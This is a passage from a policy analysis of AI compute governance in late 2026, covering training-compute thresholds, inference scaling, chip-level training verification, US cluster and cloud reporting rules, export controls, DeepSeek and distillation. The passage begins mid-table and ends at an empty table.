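|---|---|---|
| Follow the frontier | × 4.5 | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Follow a fixed danger, slow efficiency gains | ÷ 3 | 4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Follow a fixed danger, fast efficiency gains | ÷ 10 | 10²² FLOP |

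The thresholds needed for the two aims now differ by a factor of about 2,500 at the slower rate and 90,000 at the faster one. A threshold that stays at 10²⁵ serves neither aim, because it covers too many models for close monitoring of the frontier and too few to contain a particular danger.

The Act's text supports both readings. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. But the risks it lists are things like weapons and cyberattacks, and a model that can help with those doesn't become harmless when a better one appears.

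The danger threshold soon covers too many models to manage. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, or nine for each member of the EU's evaluation unit, not counting unrecorded models. A training run at 10²² FLOP costs perhaps $10,000. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds only for the 10 to 20 most advanced models and dealing with the spread of older capabilities by other means.

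The case for lowering the threshold is also weaker than the formula implies. Heim and Koessler point out that the threshold should rise if evaluations show some of the covered models to be harmless. Society may also adapt, for instance by fixing the software flaws that a model can find, so the same capability does less damage a few years later. Neither effect has a known yearly rate, so a regulator can't simply build it into the formula.

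### What the operation count leaves out

The training run itself is fairly easy to measure. Erben and colleagues describe two methods:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 comes from the roughly two operations per active parameter needed to process a token, plus about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of 6 per cent. The two methods generally agree to within a factor of two.

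Much larger errors come from what the count omits. Epoch AI, in an article with Google DeepMind's policy staff, describes several things that contribute to a model's ability but are not included in a count of the operations used to train it.

| Contribution | How regulators treat it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Usually not counted | DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute |
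| Writing synthetic training data with another model | Counted in the EU, not in the US order | For Microsoft's phi-4, equal to about 25% of pre-training compute |
| Building the reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning | Not counted | OpenAI researchers credited them for the 2025 Olympiad gold |
| Tools such as web search and coding environments | Not counted | OpenAI's o3 does much better with tools than without |

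Adding these items to the total would only partly help, because the parts of the pipeline interact and nobody knows how much a FLOP spent on a reward model is worth compared with one spent on pre-training. Synthetic data is particularly hard to handle. The Act's preamble includes the compute used to generate it in the total, but Erben and colleagues note that generating it doesn't directly update the model's parameters and that an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given text. They also ask how to count merged models, since merging ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each could produce a model that counts as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. They suggest using the compute of the largest component, mostly because that is practical.

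Inference scaling is harder still to include. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing it with pre-training, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective size = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If a user runs a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and uses 10,000 times the normal compute on an answer, the exponent of its effective training compute rises to 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it performs roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Its actual training compute would be well below every general-purpose threshold discussed here, but it would perform like a model above all of them. The 0.7 is a rough average of evidence that ranges from 0.5 to 1, which would make the same model equivalent to one trained with about 10²⁶ or 10²⁸ FLOP.

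Many techniques for using more compute at inference stop helping beyond a certain point, though OpenAI showed o3 still improving with 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model used. Heavy inference also limits how widely people can use a system, because with 10,000 times as much compute per answer, the same chips can handle only a ten-thousandth as many tasks. A threshold based on training compute therefore misses a system that can do a few very difficult tasks, which is more worrying if the risk is a single cyberattack than if it is mass fraud.

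Ord points out that a training threshold classifies a model once, before anyone uses it. If inference compute also counted, the same model could be covered by the law for one user but not for another. As a possible fix, he suggests that the law cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus smaller models, perhaps from 10²⁴ FLOP, trained to benefit from long inference. As of September 2026, none of the threshold regimes in Ansari's comparison attached any duty to inference.

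### Are thresholds good enough as a first filter?

In mid-2024 Hooker, a computer scientist, concluded that compute thresholds as governments had written them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She cited, among other evidence, a public leaderboard of open language models on which, over two years, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model below that size. For example, Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion. Hooker adds that some known harms, such as toxic output and leaks of private data, increase with model size far below 10²⁵ FLOP. She also notes that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

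Her leaderboard evidence is weaker on compute than on parameters. Llama-3 has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but was trained on far more text, and by the formula above it used about a fifth of Falcon's training compute. Because Llama-3 is also the newer model, the comparison shows that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but it doesn't show that the best model at any given time is likely to be a small one. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* observes, by contrast, that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

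Heim and Koessler, replying to Hooker, agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They therefore think it should only select models for evaluation, which would then determine the safeguards each model needs. They concede that capability tests and user numbers are better guides to danger, but those are available only once the model exists, whereas a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before starting it. Hooker's proposed risk index combines several performance measures, so it also can't be calculated until the model exists. Her other proposal, a threshold that resets automatically to a percentile of each year's models, resembles what Erben and colleagues later recommended.

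Later evidence has weakened one part of Heim and Koessler's argument. They advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much, and never more than about 14 per cent in the language models that they knew of. DeepSeek then used roughly 20 per cent of R1's compute for post-training. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study for the Commission, which recommends counting all computation that directly updates the model's parameters. He and his co-authors acknowledge that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

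The rest of the defence has held up better, largely because efficiency gains help the biggest developers too. A better training method usually works for models of many sizes, and companies have tended to use the savings to build larger or more capable models. DeepSeek's methods were as useful to OpenAI as to a start-up. New capabilities can therefore still appear first in models above the threshold, even as older ones become available below it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes this delay as a chance to study a capability and prepare defences before it spreads.

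The efficiency rates give a rough estimate of that interval. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a training run the size of Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how long developers would take to reproduce the capability with less compute than the threshold.

| Threshold | Efficiency improves 3× a year | Efficiency improves 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 42 months | 20 months |
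| 10²⁶ FLOP | 17 months | 8 months |

Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would save its evaluators a lot of work but cut this interval by more than half. The interval is useful only if officials can examine the models during it. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, but the Commission could not compel any company to give it access to a model until August 2026. By then, at the faster rate, 18 of the interval's 20 months had passed.

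## Would monitoring of chips and computing clusters have worked?

A compute threshold is only as reliable as the figures developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK relied on companies' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them. Three proposals from 2023 and early 2024 went some way towards providing one. Shavit wanted chips to keep evidence of what they had been used to train. The other two came from the Biden administration, which wanted the owners of large clusters to report them and cloud companies to identify their foreign customers.

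### How Shavit's system would work

From outside, a data centre training a medical model looks the same as one training a model for cyberattacks. Shavit compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to find out which. His system for AI would work as follows:

1. Chips take snapshots. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses it briefly and copies the piece of the model's weights in its memory. It also computes a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the copy. The owner keeps the copy, while the chip or a trusted server keeps the hash.
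2. Developers keep a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors can start from one version, repeat a short stretch of training and see whether it leads to the next. A genuine transcript accounts for the weights in the snapshots, and from it inspectors can tell how much compute the run used and on what data.
3. Governments track the supply. They register chips as they leave the factory and update the entry when somebody resells one, so inspectors know how many chips each owner has and can pick some at random.

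To protect trade secrets, inspectors would repeat the training on a neutral, offline cluster that both sides trust. They would learn whether the check succeeded without seeing the data or the weights.

Inspectors would not have to visit every chip. Suppose a fraction f of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors pick s chips at random. Each pick misses with probability 1 − f, so

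chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ˢ

If 1 per cent of the chips took part, 230 inspections give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The next table applies the formula to an owner with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It uses Shavit's assumptions that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and that the run takes 30 days.

| Forbidden run | Chips needed | Share of the owner's chips | Inspections for a 90% chance |
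|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 390 | 0.4% | 596 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,900 | 3.9% | 59 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 39,000 | 39% | 5 |

The full calculation also allows for chips that took no snapshot during the run. If each chip took one every ten days on average, 95 per cent of chips would have at least one after a month, so inspectors would need only a few more visits. Real chips run below their peak speed, so the run needs more chips, which helps the inspectors.

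Shavit also estimated how many inspectors would be needed worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Smaller training runs take more inspections to detect, so efficiency gains affect this plan too. If inspectors had to catch every run that could match a 10²⁵-FLOP model of 2023, and the compute needed fell threefold a year, they would need about 6,300 staff after three years. If it fell tenfold a year, they would need 232,000. Catching a run the size of Grok-3's would take about five. (These figures hold the number and speed of chips constant.) Random inspection is therefore practical for monitoring the frontier but not for containing capabilities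 that are a few years old.

Shavit acknowledged that no known method could prove a transcript was genuine if someone was determined to cheat. One promising safeguard was to make developers commit to their training data in advance, but he could not see how to extend it to reinforcement learning, where the data depend on what the model does during training. This was a side issue in March 2023 but became central after o1. He also acknowledged that AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and that some would have to be exempt without a reliable way to distinguish that work from AI training.

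Timing is another weakness. In Shavit's main example, inspectors discover a forbidden run within a month of its end, by which time somebody may already have copied the weights. He suggests looking for runs at a fraction of the limit, to catch violators before they finish, but the table shows that halving the size of run that inspectors look for roughly doubles the number of inspections needed.

### What became of the simpler measures

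Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired or owned a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and total computing power. That threshold is roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The cluster that trained GPT-4 averaged about 2.5 × 10¹⁸, a fortieth of the threshold, so the drafters were aiming at the next generation of clusters, whose size they judged fairly well. To train Grok-3 in two to four months, xAI needed an average of 4 to 9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Chips in large training runs usually deliver less than half their peak speed, so the cluster's peak speed was probably above the threshold.

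In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed quarterly reports that would also cover any cluster a company planned to acquire in the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). BIS thought at most 15 companies exceeded the limits for models or clusters, and estimated that the reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year.

The government did collect some information through a compulsory survey, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing large models. But according to Robusto's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, President Trump's freeze on new regulations stopped the unfinished rule in January 2025. Some Republicans in Congress had also objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information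 from industry for national defence.

The proposed rule for cloud companies was also unfinished when the freeze began. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) dates the proposal to 29 January 2024 and traces part of it to a 2021 order on cyberattacks. The rule would have required US companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of foreign customers. Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* explains that they would also have had to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks, with civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply.

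The order does not prove that governments can run this kind of reporting, although Ansari treats it as proof. Neither rule took effect, and the only test was a survey of companies the government already knew about.

Customer checks have since returned as part of export control. In May 2025 BIS announced it would drop a broader Biden-era export rule, and National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that no US export control would then restrict cloud computing as such. Suppliers could still need a licence in some cases. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* gives the example of a supplier that knows a cloud provider will use the supplier's chips to train models for companies based in China.

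In mid-November 2026 the government went further, with a BIS (2026) rule to stop companies from getting round limits on chip sales by renting the chips remotely in third countries. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), data centres and chip exporters must now investigate their customers, including who ultimately owns them.

Under the 2024 proposal, officials would have learned which foreign customers were training large models, whereas the 2026 rule is meant to deny certain customers access. Checking who owns a customer doesn't require a forecast of AI progress, so this part of the idea has held up well. The duty to report large training runs would have held up no better than any other compute threshold. The 2024 proposal also covered only foreign customers of US cloud companies, so officials would have learned nothing from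 it about the American laboratories that were training most of the leading models.

### Which of Shavit's assumptions held?

| Assumption | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The most advanced models need large-scale training | Held at the frontier, but training compute explains less of a model's ability |
| Large-scale training needs specialised chips | Held |
| A few factories make these chips | Held |
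| Chips sold before tracking began will matter less | Held for chips sold before 2023, but tracking never began |
| Copied weights and small-scale training are outside the system | Still true, and a more serious gap |

Frontier training still takes place at a few very large sites. Lee's estimate implies that Microsoft's Atlanta site can sustain about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second, well above the reporting threshold in Biden's order. Outsiders can often find these sites and estimate their size. Ansari lists electricity use and heat visible in infrared images among the signs they can look for, but warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Ansari also cautions that nobody has published an error rate for the method.

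More of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, inference scaling and distillation, but this weakens Shavit's design less than it weakens a compute threshold. Reinforcement learning and inference at scale still run on data-centre chips, and a snapshot can show which model a chip was running. Shavit gave the share of training done by reinforcement learning as an example of what a rule could cover. When o1 appeared, inspectors with three years of snapshots could have changed what they looked for.

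Inspectors would have needed many more checks to detect a smaller training run. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one chip that took part in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have had to check 59 chips out of 100,000. For a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that o1's extra training is likely to have taken, they would have had to check about 150.

Frontier training still needs specialised chips, mainly because of the fast connections between them. An H100 exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 64 for a high-end gaming card of the same period. Critics doubt that monitoring based on large clusters can keep working, because methods for training across widely separated computers are improving.

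The assumption about older chips proved wrong in a way Shavit had partly foreseen. By 2023 companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his system needs. He expected these chips to matter less as faster ones replaced them, and they surely do, given how much the leading companies have since spent on new hardware. But the newer chips don't take snapshots either, and no government has registered them all. A monitoring system that began today would also have to deal with every chip sold since 2023. Efficiency gains make untracked chips a bigger problem, since the same chips can train a more capable model each year.

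Shavit left copied weights out of his proposal because he thought it ethically unacceptable to police people's own computers. This exclusion was modest in 2023, when the best models were nearly all closed, but it is much larger now that open-weight models trail the frontier by months.

### What is ready in 2026?

Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, and the table gives some of the main ones.

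| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, coarse power monitoring, on-site inspection |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Checking a chip's location from signal delays, chip registries, customer checks |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, Shavit's proof of training, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments have approved them cryptographically |

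The methods that rivals would most need in order to trust each other's compliance with a treaty are the least developed. For example, an H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify them. The chip can also produce signed evidence of the software it is running. According to Ansari, existing versions of this feature don't work for jobs spread over many chips, so they can't be used for any frontier training, though Nvidia has said it will add support for such jobs.

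Some results for methods that are ready to use are less impressive than they look. When operators don't try to disguise their work, software can recognise AI training from a cluster's activity with 95 per cent accuracy. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of them AI training, and the software is wrong about 5 per cent of each kind. It will flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others, so about five out of six flags will be false. Inspectors could use the flags to decide where to look, but a flag alone would not be enough to accuse anyone.

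Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and four more years to get them into widespread use. If the work had started when Shavit's paper appeared in March 2023, the controls would have become widespread between late 2028 and 2031. So Shavit's full system could not have been working by now, even with prompt support from governments and chipmakers. If the work starts at the end of 2026, the controls would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

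The most detailed recent plan is for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a separate security processor in a tamper-resistant case oversees the AI chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that countries could simply adapt existing commercial security, because it was developed in a hurry and designed to resist weaker attackers. For countries that distrust each other, they suggest putting two processors on each chip, one designed by each side, and requiring their outputs to match. They give 5 per cent as an illustrative overhead for one processor and 10 per cent for two.

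Aarne and Petrie's plan also relies on random sampling. If inspectors thoroughly test one device in every thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Like Shavit's plan, it would need a register of factories, data centres and chips, including chips that lack the new hardware.

Verifying the location of chips is closer to practical use, because governments want to use it against smuggling. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that running such a network would cost less than $1 million over several years. But *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and recommends backing up the signals with physical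 inspections. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks of this kind for exported chips. The US chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the checks. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

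In mid-November 2026 Congress was still negotiating whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence act. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill allows only "periodic" inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on surprise, and that the Commerce Department could take up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the first objection follows from Shavit's formula, which assumes that owners can't predict which chips inspectors will choose. Even if the bill passes and works well, officials will learn where a chip is but not what it computes.

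Some useful methods need no new hardware. Scher suggests placing auditors inside AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He also recommends rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on a US financial regulator's programme that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government could have introduced either measure in 2023, and neither relies on a particular way of training models.

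### Privacy and cost

These measures differ greatly in how many people they affect. If 15 companies had split the 5,000 hours of cluster reporting equally, each would have spent about 330 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time. The information was commercially sensitive, but the law barred officials from publishing it unless the President judged that secrecy would harm national defence. The cloud rule would have been more intrusive, because it required companies to collect identity documents from every foreign customer with an account, most of whom have nothing to do with AI training.

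Shavit's system would leave personal computers alone and protect trade secrets better than ordinary inspections do. Developers would lose computing time to snapshots and have to store model versions that can each take up terabytes. He thought they would accept an overhead of 1 per cent far more readily than one of 20 per cent, but he could not say which overhead was more likely. Ansari expects many countries to reject hardware that lets a government switch off chips remotely, because it gives whoever controls the switch so much power over them.

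### What would a register begun in 2023 be worth today?

If the cluster reporting in Biden's order had begun on time and continued, officials would now have about three years of records on who owned the largest American clusters, where they were and how fast they could run, which they could use to check what developers report. A cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second can perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If a developer kept such a cluster busy for three months and reported no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, an official would have good reason to ask what the cluster had been used for. Without such records, outsiders have had to rely on estimates, many of them rough.

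The register would also have stayed useful despite the changes since 2023, because it would have recorded companies' total computing capacity, and the companies with the most compute still have the best models.

The US plan to monitor large computing clusters would have missed a good deal. It covered only Americans and people or companies in the United States, so it would not have applied to DeepSeek's clusters. Its size threshold, 10²⁰ operations per second, would also have excluded many capable developers. A cluster running at that speed could do all of DeepSeek-R1's training in about 11 hours, and one with less than a hundredth of that speed could do it in two months.

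Independent researchers have supplied part of what the register would have contained about the very largest sites. The register would have improved on their estimates mainly by providing exact figures and six months' notice of new clusters. That notice could have helped the EU's small evaluation unit if the US government had been willing to share it.

A register of individual chips would be more useful today than a register of clusters, but it would be much harder to create now. CSET says nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have diverted to China and other restricted countries. Cluster reports would hardly have helped, because they give total capacity and not serial numbers. If governments had started recording each chip at the factory in 2023, as Shavit proposed, investigators could at least work out which ones were missing. His directory needed only records from fewer than two dozen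 factories and regular reports from data-centre operators, so governments could have started it years before the snapshot technology was ready.

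## Did chip export controls survive efficiency gains and distillation?

With the export controls of 7 October 2022, the US government tried to decide who could buy chips, whereas a register would have shown governments who owned them. The controls took effect almost immediately and, with many changes, have been in force for four years, so there is far more evidence about them than about a pause or a ceiling.

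### What the controls restricted

The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) trace the thinking behind the rule to Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI. Buchanan argued that compute gave the United States a uniquely durable advantage, because few places make advanced chips and governments can control their export. He considered data "overvalued and overhyped" by comparison.

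The controls therefore relied on two forecasts: that the best AI would keep needing large numbers of advanced chips, and that China could neither make enough of them nor get them some other way. Both looked safe at the time. The Information's *Why America’s AI Dream Is Failing to Launch* recalls that American dominance in 2022 seemed almost unassailable.

Nvidia soon designed the H800 for Chinese customers. It had the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but a data link of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, which put it below one of the rule's two limits. Chinese companies could therefore buy it legally for about a year.

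| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | BIS drops the limit on data exchange, so the H800 now needs a licence |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory, which supplies an AI chip's processors with data |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up licensing for the whole world |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | The administration allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a share of the revenue |
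| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips in overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long-term trend towards tighter controls, though "in fits and starts". According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), the government still has to choose between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly.

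The November rule took effect on the 19th. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many US-owned companies. A data centre needs a licence if it provides Chinese companies, or companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, with more than 12 million units of total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

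An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, which is also the figure in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work over a network.

### What did DeepSeek prove?

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, on 20 January 2025. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 five months before V3.

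DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives the training time as 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the additional cost of R1 at $294,000, about a twentieth of V3's cost, although outside estimates of R1's compute imply closer to a fifth.

The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and experiments. It also assumes the chips were rented. At $30,000 each, the H800s alone would have cost $61 million to buy, about 11 times as much. A fair comparison with an American model would count only the final run for both. V3 was still remarkably cheap by that standard, but a company with only $5.6 million could not have developed it.

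Gupta and Reddie cite R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large as evidence that Chinese companies can train state-of-the-art models on chips the controls allow. This is a good argument against the 2022 rule, but a weaker one against controls in general. DeepSeek's H800 chips match the H100 in arithmetic speed and were legal because of a badly chosen limit, which BIS removed at least ten months before R1's base model began its final training run. DeepSeek's skilled team did a great deal with 2,048 good chips, but that doesn't show what it could have done without them.

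At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, 750 H100s would take five months to repeat V3's training and about 59 years to complete a run the size of Grok-3's. The November 2026 threshold therefore rules out frontier-scale training at any one overseas site, but it allows models like the one that caused alarm in January 2025, and will allow better ones as algorithms improve.

### The compute gap

Data centres give the clearest picture of what the controls did to hardware. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. They worked from satellite images:

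1. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building. AI servers use far more power than ordinary ones, so they excluded buildings with little cooling.
2. From the heat these units could remove, they estimated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers.
3. They looked for signs of use, such as vapour above the cooling towers and blurred fan blades, and concluded that three of the four were running.
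4. They used Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held, allowing four months between sale and installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.
5. They converted the total into H100-equivalents, counting each 910C as 0.76 of an H100.

Horinger's estimated capacity is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the interval is about 12 per cent.

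Horinger is now about as large as the world's largest AI data centre was 27 months ago, in August 2024. Epoch AI lists that data centre at 80,000 H100-equivalents. The largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since then, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger in early 2028.

Comparing two sites does not establish the gap between the two countries, which seems to be smaller. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, by Dan Wang, puts US computing capacity at roughly seven times China's, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. The gap in current production is larger. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will sell chips equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's,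 though Nvidia's customers are all over the world.

Chinese companies have more compute than Huawei's output suggests, partly because they rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than Huawei will produce that year. The figure is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, the overseas loophole was as important to Chinese laboratories as the entire domestic supply of new chips.

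### The capability gap

The gap between the models is much narrower than the two years that separate the largest data centres. R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six months until recently, while Wang puts it at six to nine. The estimate from open-weight models was similar, at seven or eight months by late 2026. These are rough judgements, but nobody puts the lead near two years.

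A lead in months also hides differences between tasks. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, as probably the most capable Chinese model at the time. Moonshot called it comparable to the best American models. British and American government testers measured its cyber abilities that month, and Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report the results:

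| Test | Kimi K3 | Best US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, out of 41, that the model exploited to run any code it chose | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference. Even so, K3 was much further behind on the hardest task than Moonshot's general comparison implied. But export controls on chips had evidently not prevented Moonshot from releasing an open-weight model that could sometimes carry out a whole network attack by itself.

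### How distillation gets round a chip control

Export controls block chip shipments, but developers in China can still get answers from American models over the internet. They can ask a difficult question once, save the answer and train their own models on it as often as they like. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was why distillation attracted teams short of computing power.

Distillation in China has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In a paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and ended up with 10,750 examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.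 In 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in various languages, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models. Companies have since developed software to automate the process.

Chip controls can hardly affect this step because it takes so little compute. If each of the 10,750 examples was 5,000 tokens long, training a 72-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 20 hours on one H100. But Alibaba had first trained that model on 18 trillion tokens, which took more than 300,000 times as much compute. Distillation takes little compute only for a developer that already has a good base model, and training one still takes many chips.

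Reuters also found that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. The documents show that the practice is common, but not how much it contributed to the best Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

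Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. In January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies published a manufacturing policy that encourages distillation but does not tell companies to use American models. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and offered to act against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. According to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Anthropic was then urging tighter export controls, arguing that distillation was helping Chinese rivals catch up quickly. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial reason to make this argument.

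### What delayed the Chinese models of late 2026?

On 26 November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai was behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters planned for release that month. One source partly blamed OpenAI's and Anthropic's increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. KIberblick, citing *The Information*, adds that Nvidia chips abroad had been decisive in developing Kimi K3.

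The reports rely on unnamed insiders and mix a delay that had already happened with delays that people feared. The chip rule had been in force for a week, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule can therefore explain very little of what had gone wrong by November.

| Cause | What it could explain | What it cannot explain |
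|---|---|---|
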